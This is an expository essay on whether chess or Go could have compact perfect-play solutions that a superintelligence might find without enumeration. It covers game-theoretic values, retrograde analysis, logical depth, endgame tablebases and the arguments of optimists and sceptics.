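# Could a superintelligence solve vast games without enumerating them? The arguments for and against compact solutions

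## What it means to solve a game and to compress the solution

Solving a game means finding out how it ends when both players play perfectly. Fuller senses of the term also require finding the moves that lead to that result. Computers have solved Connect Four, checkers and Othello, but nobody has solved chess or Go. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions and Go roughly 10^170, so no computer anyone can now imagine could check them one at a time.

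Perfect play in some games with enormous numbers of positions can be described in one line, so working through the positions may not be the only way to solve a game. Some people expect that a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including mathematics) would find a short description of perfect play for chess or Go too, without working through every position. Others hold that perfect play in these games results from the whole tree of possible games and has no shortcut. The disagreement depends on what counts as a solution and what counts as a short one.

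### Every position has a value

Chess, Go, checkers, Othello and Connect Four are all games in which two players take turns, both see everything on the board, chance plays no part, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Their rules also ensure that every game ends. In chess, the fifty-move draw rule does this.

In such a game, every position has a game-theoretic value, the result (win, draw or loss) if both sides play perfectly from there. Perfect play never worsens this value for the player who moves. Garrido Merchán (2026) writes this condition as an equation in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*. Let v(s) be +1, 0 or −1 when position s is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. A move from s to a new position t is perfect exactly when −v(t) = v(s). The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's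 loss is the mover's win.

The theorem that every position has such a value is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. In the modern form that *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) quotes and generalises, either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives a short proof, first for games without draws, by induction on the size of the game. Each of White's possible first moves leads to a smaller game, in which, by assumption, one side has a winning strategy. If any of these smaller games is a win for White, White makes the move that leads to it and wins. If all of them are wins for Black, Black can win whatever White plays first. Allowing draws makes the proof longer but doesn't change the idea.

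According to *Cops and Robbers, Game Theory and Zermelo's Early Results* (2014), Zermelo asked how long White might need to force a win from a winning position, and claimed that the win never takes more moves than the game has positions. The mathematician Dénes König found a gap in the argument, because Zermelo had assumed that Black would never change his behaviour when a winning position recurred. Zermelo accepted the criticism and gave a new proof.

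The theorem gives no practical way to find the value. Claude Shannon made this point in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He imagined two players of unlimited intellect who sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment. Then one of them either resigns or offers a draw, which the other accepts.

### A pile of stones

A very small game illustrates what such a player would know. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

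We can solve the game backward from the end. With no stones left, the player to move has already lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two stones, the player to move takes everything and wins. With three, the player must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. With four, the player wins by taking one and leaving the opponent with three. Each row of the table depends only on the two rows above it.

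| Stones in the pile | Piles the player can leave | Value for the player to move | Winning move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | lost | none |
| 1 | 0 | won | take 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | won | take 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | lost | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | won | take 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | won | take 2 |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | lost | none |
| 7 | 6 or 5 | won | take 1 |
| 8 | 7 or 6 | won | take 2 |
| 9 | 8 or 7 | lost | none |

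The lost piles are 0, 3, 6 and 9, which suggests that a pile is lost for the player to move if it is divisible by three and won otherwise. Ten rows do not prove this for larger piles, but a proof is easy to find. Taking one or two stones from a multiple of three never leaves another multiple of three. Any other number has a remainder of one or two when divided by three, and taking that many stones leaves a multiple of three. So a player who faces a pile not divisible by three can leave a multiple of three on every turn until the opponent faces zero and loses.

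This rule makes the table unnecessary. A pile of 10^170 stones gives a game with nearly as many positions as Go. The digits of that number add up to one, so the remainder is one, and the winning move is to take one stone. The number of positions in a game therefore does not determine how hard the game is to solve. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a similar game in which players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 10. After the opening move, the first player wins by answering every choice n with 11 − n, so that each exchange adds up to eleven, just as each exchange of stones can add up to three.

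The same pile also illustrates the difference between strong play, perfect play and knowing that play is perfect, which discussions of chess often confuse. Someone who has memorised the ten rows and guesses above nine plays well enough to beat most newcomers. Someone who always leaves a multiple of three when possible plays perfectly, even without knowing why it works. Knowing that this play is perfect also requires the argument about remainders. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any human, but that doesn't show they play perfectly, and nobody has proved that they do.

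### Minimax and retrograde analysis

Two standard procedures carry the backward reasoning of the stone pile over to every game in the family.

Minimax scores each finished game from White's side as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backward one move at a time to the start of the game. A position where White is to move takes the highest score among the positions White can reach, and a position where Black is to move takes the lowest score among those Black can reach. The score this gives the starting position is the value of the game. In Shannon's small worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first of the three moves and the position is worth +1. These scores are estimates of advantage, since Shannon's program would stop after a few moves, but the same arithmetic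 applied to finished games gives exact values.

A minimax program can follow one line of play at a time and then discard it, so it needs very little memory. But the plain version is slow, because it examines a position again whenever a different order of moves leads there. The game that starts with nine stones can run in 55 different ways but has only ten positions.

Retrograde analysis works on positions instead. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, lays out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

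1. List all positions, and mark those where the game is over as won, lost or drawn.
2. Mark as won every position from which some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark as lost every position from which every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds no new marks.
5. Give the positions still unmarked the value that the rules prescribe, usually a draw, since neither side can force a win from them.

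On the stone pile, the first pass marks 1 and 2 as won, then 3 as lost, and so on upwards. Nothing is left for step 5 because the game has no draws. In chess, where pieces can move back and forth forever, many positions are left for step 5. Retrograde analysis produces endgame tablebases, which store the exact value of every chess position with few pieces. Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces.

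The method avoids minimax's repeated work, but the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of positions. Considine (2024) observes in *Compressed Game Solving* that in earlier work, even writing down the answers took time proportional to the number of positions.

### Three grades of solution

The usual vocabulary for solved games comes from a doctoral thesis. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three grades:

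- An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position and nothing more.
- A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this value from the start, for either player.
- A strong solution gives perfect play from every legal position.

The first grade of solution can be proved without identifying a single good move. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. These two facts imply that the first player can always win, but the proof doesn't show how. Shannon made a similar argument about a version of chess in which players may pass. White can get at least a draw in this version, because either White has a winning first move or White can pass, which leaves Black in the mirror image of a position where the player to move had no way to win. The argument does not apply to ordinary chess, which forbids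 passing.

The second and third grades, weak and strong solutions, differ in what happens after a mistake. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so a weak solution only has to guarantee a draw, and it may miss a win when the opponent blunders. A strong solution has to take that win. It must therefore also cover all the positions that sensible play never reaches, and these can be most of the game. By Considine's figures, the weak solution of checkers used 3.9 × 10^13 solved positions out of 5 × 10^20, about one in thirteen million.

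Allis counted a game as weakly or strongly solved only if the strategy could run "under reasonable resources", by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because searching the full game tree is a valid strategy in principle.

### How many positions there are

The state space of a game is the set of its legal positions, which Allis counts as those that play can reach from the start. He uses tic-tac-toe to show how to calculate its size. Nine squares that can each be empty or hold a cross or a nought give 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. There must be as many crosses as noughts, or one more, which leaves 6,046. Removing the positions where play continued after a win leaves 5,478. For larger games this last step is too hard to do exactly, so Allis also tested random sampling on tic-tac-toe.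 He drew a thousand arrangements at a time, found the share that was legal and multiplied it by the number of arrangements he was drawing from. Ten trials gave estimates between 4,920 and 5,983, with an average of 5,479.

His figure for Othello comes from the same method, as does the best figure for chess, by the computer scientist John Tromp. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* describes a random sample of two million positions. For each one, he and his helpers produced either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game could. *On the number of chess positions*, which he posted as johntromp, used an earlier sample of one million to estimate the number of legal positions at (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44 with 95 per cent confidence.

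Tromp counted the legal positions in Connect Four exactly, and Böck (2025) confirmed the count with a different program in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. More surprisingly, the number of legal Go positions is also known exactly, and Tromp prints all 171 digits of it in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*. Legal positions make up about 1.2 per cent of the 3^361 ways to make each of the board's 361 points empty, black or white.

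| Game | Legal positions | Kind of figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four (7 × 6) | about 4.5 × 10^12 | exact count, rounded | Tromp's count, confirmed by Böck |
| Checkers (8 × 8) | 5 × 10^20 | figure from the 2007 solution | Schaeffer and colleagues, cited by Considine |
| Othello (8 × 8) | about 10^28 | estimate from random samples | Allis |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 | estimate from random samples | Tromp |
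| Go (19 × 19) | about 2.1 × 10^170 | exact count, rounded | Tromp |

The Go figure covers only arrangements of stones. It leaves out whose turn it is and the game's history, which can matter because the rules of Go forbid certain repetitions.

*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts the roughly 10^170 legal positions on a 19×19 Go board without listing them. It derives recurrences that build up the count for a large board piece by piece. The running time grows mainly with the width of the board, by a factor below 5.4 for each extra column, or less than 10^14 for nineteen columns before some smaller factors. Computing an exact fact about a vast set of positions can thus take far less work than visiting each of them. Legality is a much simpler property than being won, though. A Go position is legal if every connected group of stones touches an empty point, and one can check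 that without looking ahead.

The much larger number often cited for chess, 10^120, is Shannon's estimate of the number of possible games, not positions. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 10^3 possibilities, and a typical game of 40 moves by each side gives (10^3)^40 = 10^120. Games can greatly outnumber positions because different games can pass through the same positions in different sequences. A pile of 100 stones, from which players take one or two at a time, has 101 positions and about 5.7 × 10^20 possible games. For Othello, Allis estimated about 10^58 games and 10^28 positions.

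Shannon separately estimated the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43. His formula counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, so it ignores captures and promotions and includes many arrangements that no game could produce. His estimate is still within a factor of about a hundred of the modern figure.

### Length and time per move

Allis's condition about reasonable resources mixes two quantities that are better kept separate. One is the length of the solution, meaning all the program and data a player must store in advance. The other is the time the player then needs to produce a move. A compact solution is far smaller than the table of positions and yields a perfect move within Allis's several minutes. The rule for the stone pile is compact, since it takes one line to write and one division to apply.

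Chess has two perfect solutions in principle, but each fails on one of the two quantities. The first is the rules of the game plus the minimax procedure, which together fit on a few pages. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own estimate of 10^120 variations implies about 10^106 years. Alpha-beta search, the standard refinement of minimax, skips replies that cannot change the result. With ideal move ordering, it examines about the square root of the number of variations, but that is still 10^60, far too many to search.

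The second solution is the full table, which Shannon called a "dictionary" of positions. The player can move almost instantly by looking up each position reachable in one move and picking the best, but the problem is the table's length. Storing win, draw or loss for 4.8 × 10^44 chess positions takes around 10^44 bytes without compression. For Go, the table would need about 10^90 entries for every atom in the observable universe.

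Considine describes the same tradeoff between storage and lookup time in general terms. In a game with n positions, an ordinary table takes space proportional to n and answers a query in constant time. Minimax with a depth of p moves stores only the number p, but takes time that grows exponentially with p. Considine's method is meant to fall between the two, with storage that grows more slowly than n and lookups that stay fast.

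A short program can already print the entire chess table, given enough time, because it needs only the rules and an exhaustive analysis. The table therefore has a short description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, however long that program runs. It is unclear whether any short program for the table is also fast. The running time that nearly shortest programs need to produce an object is called its logical depth.

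Garrido Merchán makes the same point about neural networks. Zermelo proved that a perfect strategy exists, and a large enough network can always represent it, for example by storing one entry per position, but how small the network can be remains open. He cautions that a working construction only puts an upper limit on the size needed, and that no experiment can observe the minimum directly. A single short, fast program for perfect chess would show that the game has a compact solution, but no number of failed attempts to find one would show that it doesn't.

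Shannon noted that a machine could play chess perfectly if it had an exact scoring function, one that returned +1, 0 or −1 for any position after a brief calculation. It would score the result of each legal move and choose the best. Such functions exist for some games, including the stone-pile game. Shannon thought, though he gave no proof, that chess would probably never have a simple one because its rules are arbitrary and complicated.

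Length and time per move don't measure how hard a compact solution is to find or to prove perfect. Finding one might itself require enumerating the positions, and the proof could be far longer than the solution. Both difficulties bear on what a superintelligence could do, but they arise only if a compact solution exists. For chess, one extreme is a description of a few pages that takes more than 10^90 years to give a move, and the other is a table of 10^44 entries that gives a move instantly. The question is whether chess or Go has a solution between these extremes, short enough to store and able to give a perfect move within minutes.

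## The case that a compact solution exists and could be found

For a superintelligence to solve chess or Go without enumeration, a compact solution must exist and the superintelligence must be able to find it. The arguments for these two claims come from sources that include a complexity theorist's blog post, a Nobel lecture and a forum for chess programmers. Some of the people who made these arguments were not writing about exact solutions.

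### Short rules, huge table

Ken Regan, a complexity theorist and international chess master, calls the complete table of perfect play "The Book of Chess". In *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010), he observes that this book has "almost no information in classical terms", because the rules of chess determine every entry and fit on half a page. One more line is enough to specify a particular position. So the table has very low Kolmogorov complexity.

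The chess table's short description makes it rare among tables of its size. There are 3^(4.8 × 10^44) ways to assign a win, draw or loss to every chess position, so specifying one of them takes about 7.6 × 10^44 bits. A ten-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so there are only 2^80,000 programs of that length, and each prints at most one table. Nearly all possible tables therefore have no description much shorter than themselves. Since the chess table does have one, perfect play is not a mass of unrelated facts, which no intelligence could compress.

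But the argument does not settle whether entries can be computed quickly. A table of the prime factors of every 600-digit number also follows from a one-line rule, yet nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to produce an arbitrary entry quickly. Regan writes that the chess table has great logical depth if computing one entry requires building roughly the whole table. He does not claim to know whether it does, but he reports that nobody knows how to decide even a single position with much less work than the backward process takes.

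Regan illustrates this with a six-piece position that could have arisen from a game in the 2010 world championship match. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but the only winning first move is a quiet king move that Regan could not explain, and both kings then move all over the board. He says the entries "sure look random" even though they follow from half a page of rules.

Regan also describes a shortcut that would save about 90 per cent of the storage space but fails. Chess programs easily look nine or ten single moves ahead, so the idea is to store only the positions whose distance from checkmate is a multiple of ten and have the program search for the nearest one. But a losing defender can play an inferior move that brings checkmate closer by several moves at once. The game then skips the stored positions, and the search may never reach one.

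Regan has more hope for "short descriptions for whole hosts of positions", rules that classify a large group of positions as all won or all drawn and leave only a small remainder to list individually. A modest number of such rules covering all of chess would be a compact solution. He asks whether they are feasible and leaves the question open.

### One board is not every board

Theorists have proved that chess becomes intractable as the board grows. Optimists reply that this theorem concerns a single method that has to handle every input, however large. Ordinary chess has only one board, of 64 squares, and a solver may use any peculiarity of that board. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that even if no fast general method exists, a person or an AI may solve one case by "exploiting a regularity in the particular instance", or may find a heuristic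 or an approximation good enough.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern develops this reply at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which answers the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that computational hardness will limit what AI can do. In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains only slightly from doing so. Gwern replies that the proofs of hardness concern "general solutions with deterministic exactly-optimal worst-case behavior", and that an agent can drop any of these requirements. The essay lists seven ways to get around computational hardness, roughly from the least to the most important in practice. The last column below, which applies each of them to chess, is not part of the essay.

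| Way round worst-case hardness | Example in the essay | Would the play still be perfect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find that the hardness result is wrong, does not apply or rests on a false conjecture | quantum computers, which a proof about classical ones does not cover | yes, if a fast method followed |
| Use randomness | repeating a fallible algorithm until errors are rarer than hardware faults | almost certainly |
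| Settle for good average speed | shortest tours through up to 85,900 cities | yes, but some positions might take too long |
| Specialise | sorting numbers faster than any method that only compares items | yes |
| Accept an approximation | a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest | no |
| Change the problem | floor markings that show warehouse robots where they are | no |
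| Solve problems that people cannot or will not | working out where a photograph was taken | no |

The three ways that Gwern ranks as most important in practice all give up perfect play. This doesn't matter for the essay's purpose, because Gwern argues that complexity does not keep AI from being powerful, not that chess can be solved exactly. Gwern describes chess and Go as having "already fallen", meaning that programs far surpass people at them. Gwern calculates from ratings that Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which it could do while making mistakes in every game. The essay concludes that complexity classes show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

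Specialisation is the most relevant of the seven for an exact solution. It works for sorting because a program can use each number's digits to put it in its place without comparing it with the others. Specialising to the 8 × 8 board would require a feature of chess that a program could use in a similar way. The argument removes an obstacle, but it doesn't identify such a feature.

This argument would also remove the obstacle to solving problems that almost nobody expects to crack. A cipher with a fixed key length is also a single finite problem, so theorems about ever larger inputs don't cover it. Yet in the comments under *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers.

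### Laws in place of lists

Another argument is from precedent. People have repeatedly faced spaces too large to search and found a rule that shortened the search or made it unnecessary. The rule for the stone pile is a small example, and the exact count of legal Go positions is a larger one. If large spaces often have hidden structure, chess may have it too.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a modern version of this argument in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024). He puts the number of shapes a typical protein could take at about 10^300. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. He infers that something in the energy landscape must guide them. DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000 known structures to predict a protein's shape with errors smaller than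 the width of an atom. Hassabis describes AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the same way, as a program that learns a model of a vast space and uses it to guide a search. He conjectures that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

Proteins fold quickly, so a fast process existed before anyone modelled it. Demis Hassabis draws confidence from this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. There is no such guarantee for chess, because nobody has ever observed anything that plays it both quickly and perfectly.

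In the same interview, Hassabis says he expects nature to be learnable because proteins, mountains and planetary orbits have all survived long processes that shaped them and gave them structure. He says the conjecture may fail for man-made or abstract problems such as factorising large numbers. If the numbers contain no pattern, "you have to do brute force". In a later conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he again spoke of "most natural systems". Chess and Go are both man-made. Hassabis counts Go among the successes, but AlphaGo succeeded by beating a champion, which left the value of Go's starting position unknown.

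Rubik's Cube is a closer precedent, because it is an artificial puzzle and people now know a great deal about its best solutions. In *Decryption Might Work For Chess*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, towforce and DrCliche (2022) argued over whether the cube is relevant to chess. Towforce recalled that in the early 1980s people bought books to learn how to solve the cube at all. Nobody knew that 20 turns are always enough, and the roughly 1.3 × 10^25 sequences of 20 turns were too many to search. Phone apps now give short solutions at once. Towforce compared doubts about a simple algorithm for chess to the doubts someone might have had about the cube forty years earlier.

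DrCliche answered that the cube has strict symmetries. Its turns form a mathematical group, meaning they combine and cancel according to fixed algebraic rules, which fast solvers exploit. Chess has no known structure of this kind. Solving the cube also depends less on rules alone than the story suggests. According to DrCliche, programs that find provably shortest solutions rely on a search plus tens to thousands of megabytes of tables, and some positions still take them hours or weeks. Programs that solve the cube instantly rarely find the shortest solution.

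After this exchange, towforce conceded that chess is harder than the cube and that the whole idea might be wrong. The plan towforce then sketched was to find a fairly simple function that evaluates most positions well, keep improving it, work out in human terms what it is doing, and use that knowledge to solve the game. This is a sensible way to look for structure, but it doesn't include a way to turn a very good evaluation into an exact one.

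### Could perfect play fit in a network?

Strong chess programs are surprisingly compact. Regan noted that by 2010 a $50 laptop program could probably beat Garry Kasparov, and today's best programs add neural networks but still run on ordinary computers. If programs this small can play far above human level, perhaps a program that plays perfectly would need to be only somewhat larger.

The boldest version of this idea comes from the forum Hacker News, where GistNoesis conjectured that a neural network with fewer than 10 billion weights could encode perfect chess. At four bytes each, 10 billion weights would take up 40 gigabytes, and each weight would have to account for nearly 5 × 10^34 positions. GistNoesis reported no experiment to support the figure. Another user, jll29, replied that the conjecture is "certainly not the mainstream view" and needs evidence.

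GistNoesis argued that as players improve, they consider fewer candidate moves in each position, which dramatically shrinks the tree they have to search. Looking 80 single moves ahead with 30 candidates each time means searching about 10^118 lines of play. With two candidates the number falls to about 10^24, and with an average of 1.1 it is only about 2,000. A network that chose candidates well enough could search to the end of the game, or to a position whose value it already knew. GistNoesis proposed training one in stages, first on positions with two pieces, then three, and so on up to 32, with each stage relying on the one before.

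A short rule can cover any number of positions, as it does for the stone pile and for Nim, the game GistNoesis cited. This is why one objection in the thread fails, that the number of possible games is far too large for 10 billion weights.

A more serious problem with the shrinking tree is that discarding moves by judgement usually works, but perfect play requires never discarding the only good one. Regan's 99-move win begins with the kind of move that judgement rejects. So the argument assumes a network that can already identify which moves are safe to ignore, and that ability is most of what a solution would have to provide.

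A program's strength also doesn't show how close it is to perfect play. Ratings measure results against opponents who also make mistakes, in positions that such opponents tend to reach. Regan reports that in the deciding game of the 2010 world championship, Viswanathan Anand calculated 11 moves ahead to a winning endgame, while many programs rated his move a blunder that allowed a draw. Programs are much stronger now, but researchers can measure their mistakes directly only in positions whose exact values are known. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) did this by comparing the network-based program Leela Chess Zero with endgame tablebases.

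GistNoesis also proposed testing whether the finished network's values obey the minimax rule at every position. If they do, and the final positions have the right values, all the values are correct. In reply, jibal called the test insufficient. GistNoesis was right about the logic, but the rule has to hold at all 4.8 × 10^44 positions, and testing a sample leaves the rest unchecked.

### Structure that mathematicians missed

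People have studied chess for centuries without finding a compact solution. Optimists can answer that this failure is weaker evidence against one than it used to be, because AI systems have begun to find mathematical structure that experts had missed.

Their best example is the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. Erdős found grids for which this number grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Mathematicians then simplified and verified the argument, as *Stellar Colosseum* (2026)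 recounts. The argument shows that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is above zero and does not depend on n.

The proof was checked more thoroughly than usual. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. That version assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them, as does another version produced by a separate team's system. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon calls the result "an outstanding achievement" and notes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do what the AI did.

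A second system came close to repeating the discovery. *Stellar Colosseum* reports a run on the same problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea, which came from number theory. But the people who ran it already knew that a counterexample existed, which is a large hint about where to look.

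Quanta Magazine reported that the result was not definitive and that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The magazine also noted that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from problems that Erdős posed, which are a narrow sample from which to predict success with chess. To refute Erdős's conjecture, the model needed one family of arrangements that broke it, whereas a compact solution of chess has to be right about every position in a game whose rules people chose for enjoyment.

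The unit distance problem had a counterexample, and a capable enough search found it. The more fundamental question for chess is whether there is any structure to find. The unit distance result makes it more likely that a superintelligence would find a compact solution of chess if one exists, but it hardly affects the chance that one does. Such progress could even end up counting against the optimists, because the better these systems become at uncovering hidden structure, the stronger the evidence against a compact solution would be if they searched chess thoroughly and found none.

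## The case that perfect play has no shortcut

Sceptics agree that the short rules of chess determine the value of every position, but they doubt that anyone can work out those values without doing most of the enumeration. Nobody has proved them right. Their case relies on a measure of how much computation an object requires, and on solved endgames whose winning moves nobody can explain.

### Short to describe, slow to compute

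Regan's suggestion that the chess table may have great logical depth uses a measure devised by the physicist Charles Bennett. A long string of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity, although nothing interesting went into making it. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) proposes instead to measure the computation needed to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be printed by a program at least s bits shorter.

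A string of coin tosses is shallow because the shortest program for it just lists the tosses, which is fast. A million zeros are also shallow, since a short loop prints them quickly. A deep object has a short program too, but that program is slow, and every fast program is longer because it includes information that a longer computation could have derived.

The measure is uninformative for a single chess position, because the program "print draw" is both short and fast. It is also of little use for the whole table, because writing out 4.8 × 10^44 entries takes at least that many steps, and retrograde analysis takes only a modest multiple of that. Regan's suggestion concerns only the part of the table that a player needs when starting from a given position.

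Suppose that part contains a trillion positions. The table below compares three programs that could print the values of those positions. The lengths of the first two programs are assumptions, and the length of the third follows from the number of bits needed to record a win, draw or loss.

| Program | Length | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules plus retrograde analysis | 10 kilobytes | enough to process most of the 4.8 × 10^44 positions |
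| A compact solution, if one exists | 1 gigabyte | minutes per position at most |
| The values written out in full | about 200 gigabytes | almost none |

Sceptics think no compact solution exists. If they are right, every fast program is about 200 gigabytes long, though a slow 10-kilobyte program could derive nearly all of its contents. The values would then be deep, with a significance of about 200 gigabytes. If a one-gigabyte solution existed, the values would still be deep, but with a significance of about one gigabyte. So chess could have both great logical depth and a compact solution. To rule out a compact solution, a sceptic would have to show that the significance exceeds the size of any program a computer could store.

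Depth does limit how anyone could find a compact solution. According to Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The rules of chess are shallow because they are short. If the trillion values are deep, no quick calculation can produce them from the rules. A compact solution prints the values quickly, so it must also be deep, and whoever finds it must either do a long computation or be extraordinarily lucky. If that computation is nearly as long as full enumeration, even a superintelligence cannot avoid it.

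Nobody knows how long the computation must take. Bennett lists the lack of tight lower bounds among the weaknesses of his measure, logical depth. Nobody can point to a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses, because theorists have not settled whether every problem solvable in polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time.

### Endgames that nobody can explain

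Endgame tablebases give exact answers for chess positions with few pieces, and many of those answers are baffling. Ken Thompson computed tables for endings with up to five pieces, which, according to Regan, overturned centuries of belief that certain endings were drawn. Some of the wins require more than 100 perfect moves. By 2010, researchers working on seven-piece endings had found a position where forcing a winning capture takes 517 moves. The computer ran for months and reached this position on its 1,034th backward pass, when it was the only position left to mark for that set of pieces, apart from mirror images.

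In Regan's 99-move win, White has two rooks and a pawn against a queen. Dick Lipton, whose blog published the essay, couldn't explain the first move either. With best play by both sides, the game reaches a position with mate in 56. White then checks twice with a rook and returns it to its starting square, which produces the same position with Black to move. Chess players know this as zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. The benefit is usually immediate, but Regan has no idea why it works here.

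The chess writer Tim Krabbé had a similar reaction to a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights. He compared playing through the moves to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian, and wrote that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

Regan also has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's ability to explain perfect play. When a chess program consults the tablebases during its search, its lookups scatter across the files, so the computer cannot keep the relevant part in fast memory. Rybka 3, the world champion program at the time, played best when it consulted them rarely or never. Regan takes this as a sign that the search does not stay in one region of the table. The order in which the files store positions may be part of the cause, though, and he asks whether a better order would help.

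The longest wins are a biased sample because people publish them for being extreme. Many of them would also be draws in ordinary chess under the fifty-move rule. Krabbé's 262-move win would be a draw, for example, because it has no pawns to move and so few pieces to capture. The World Chess Federation once allowed exceptions because of Thompson's tables, but it restored the full rule in 1992.

Some of the strangeness may also come from asking for the fastest win. In the position with mate in 56, White has four winning moves besides the fastest one. Black can answer two of them by quickly forcing White back to the same position. The other two may be independent wins, but they lengthen the mate to 72 and 74 moves. Perfect play only has to preserve the win, so a compact solution could take a slower route that is easier to describe, as long as it doesn't keep repeating positions. Regan thinks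 short rules would be easier to find for tables that record only wins and draws than for tables that also record distances. Allowing slower wins doesn't help with the first move of the 99-move win, where White has no alternative.

People have also extracted some rules from endings that once looked hopeless. The grandmaster John Nunn has written books based on patterns he found in the tablebases. Regan spent a long time on an ending from the 2007 world championship tournament in which a bishop and four pawns faced a knight and four pawns. For one arrangement of the pawns, he believes that Black draws only when the knight can reach h6. He had not finished checking this, but it is the kind of short rule that a compact solution would need. A commenter under his essay pointed to Go endgames for which Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe used computers to find a rule that people can learn and use to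 find wins that the best players had missed.

These rules cover small families of positions, and each took experts a lot of work. They show that failing to see a pattern is weak evidence that none exists, but they don't establish that similar rules cover most of chess.

### Brute facts and exhaustive search

Gwern argued in an essay that complexity is no bar to powerful AI, but is sceptical that perfect endgame play has a shortcut. In an exchange with the AI policy researcher David Manheim, Gwern called the moves in endgame databases brute facts determined by the whole game tree. Unlike a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, these moves have no small, self-contained explanation. Gwern thought there was probably nothing in them to understand, even for an arbitrarily intelligent agent.

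Manheim had started the exchange by asking whether people would always be able to understand what a superintelligence does. He had offered chess as an encouraging case, because players can mostly follow the games of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess. In answer to Gwern, he distinguished problems that intelligence can solve from those that only exhaustive search can solve. As he understood it, AI outperforms people in endgames because it uses memorised tables or looks further ahead, not because it judges moves better. He argued that as the number of possibilities grows exponentially, intelligence helps less and less in finding rare solutions. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a blog post from the venture firm Pebblebed, argues more generally that the limits set by complexity theory hold however clever the solver is.

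Manheim is right that a genius and a simple program do equally well if all they can do is check every case. But ingenuity can reduce the number of cases, as it did when people discovered alpha-beta search by thinking about the structure of search. The two sides dispute whether chess allows further reductions. Another participant in the exchange replied to Gwern that there may be an elegant way of looking at these endgames which nobody has found, and that present AI may be too weak to write the textbook.

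Gwern's claim is about explanation, which is different from computation. Nobody could give a satisfying reason for the hundredth digit of Tromp's count of Go positions, yet Tromp computed it without enumerating them. A value can be a brute fact in Gwern's sense and still take much less computation to find than enumeration would. So even if the 99-move win has no explanation that would satisfy a grandmaster, a fast program might find its first move.

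The tables' random appearance also does not prove that there is no shortcut. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the string quickly with a short program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an observer with realistic computing power and no seed, the string contains almost as much unpredictable information as real coin tosses. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

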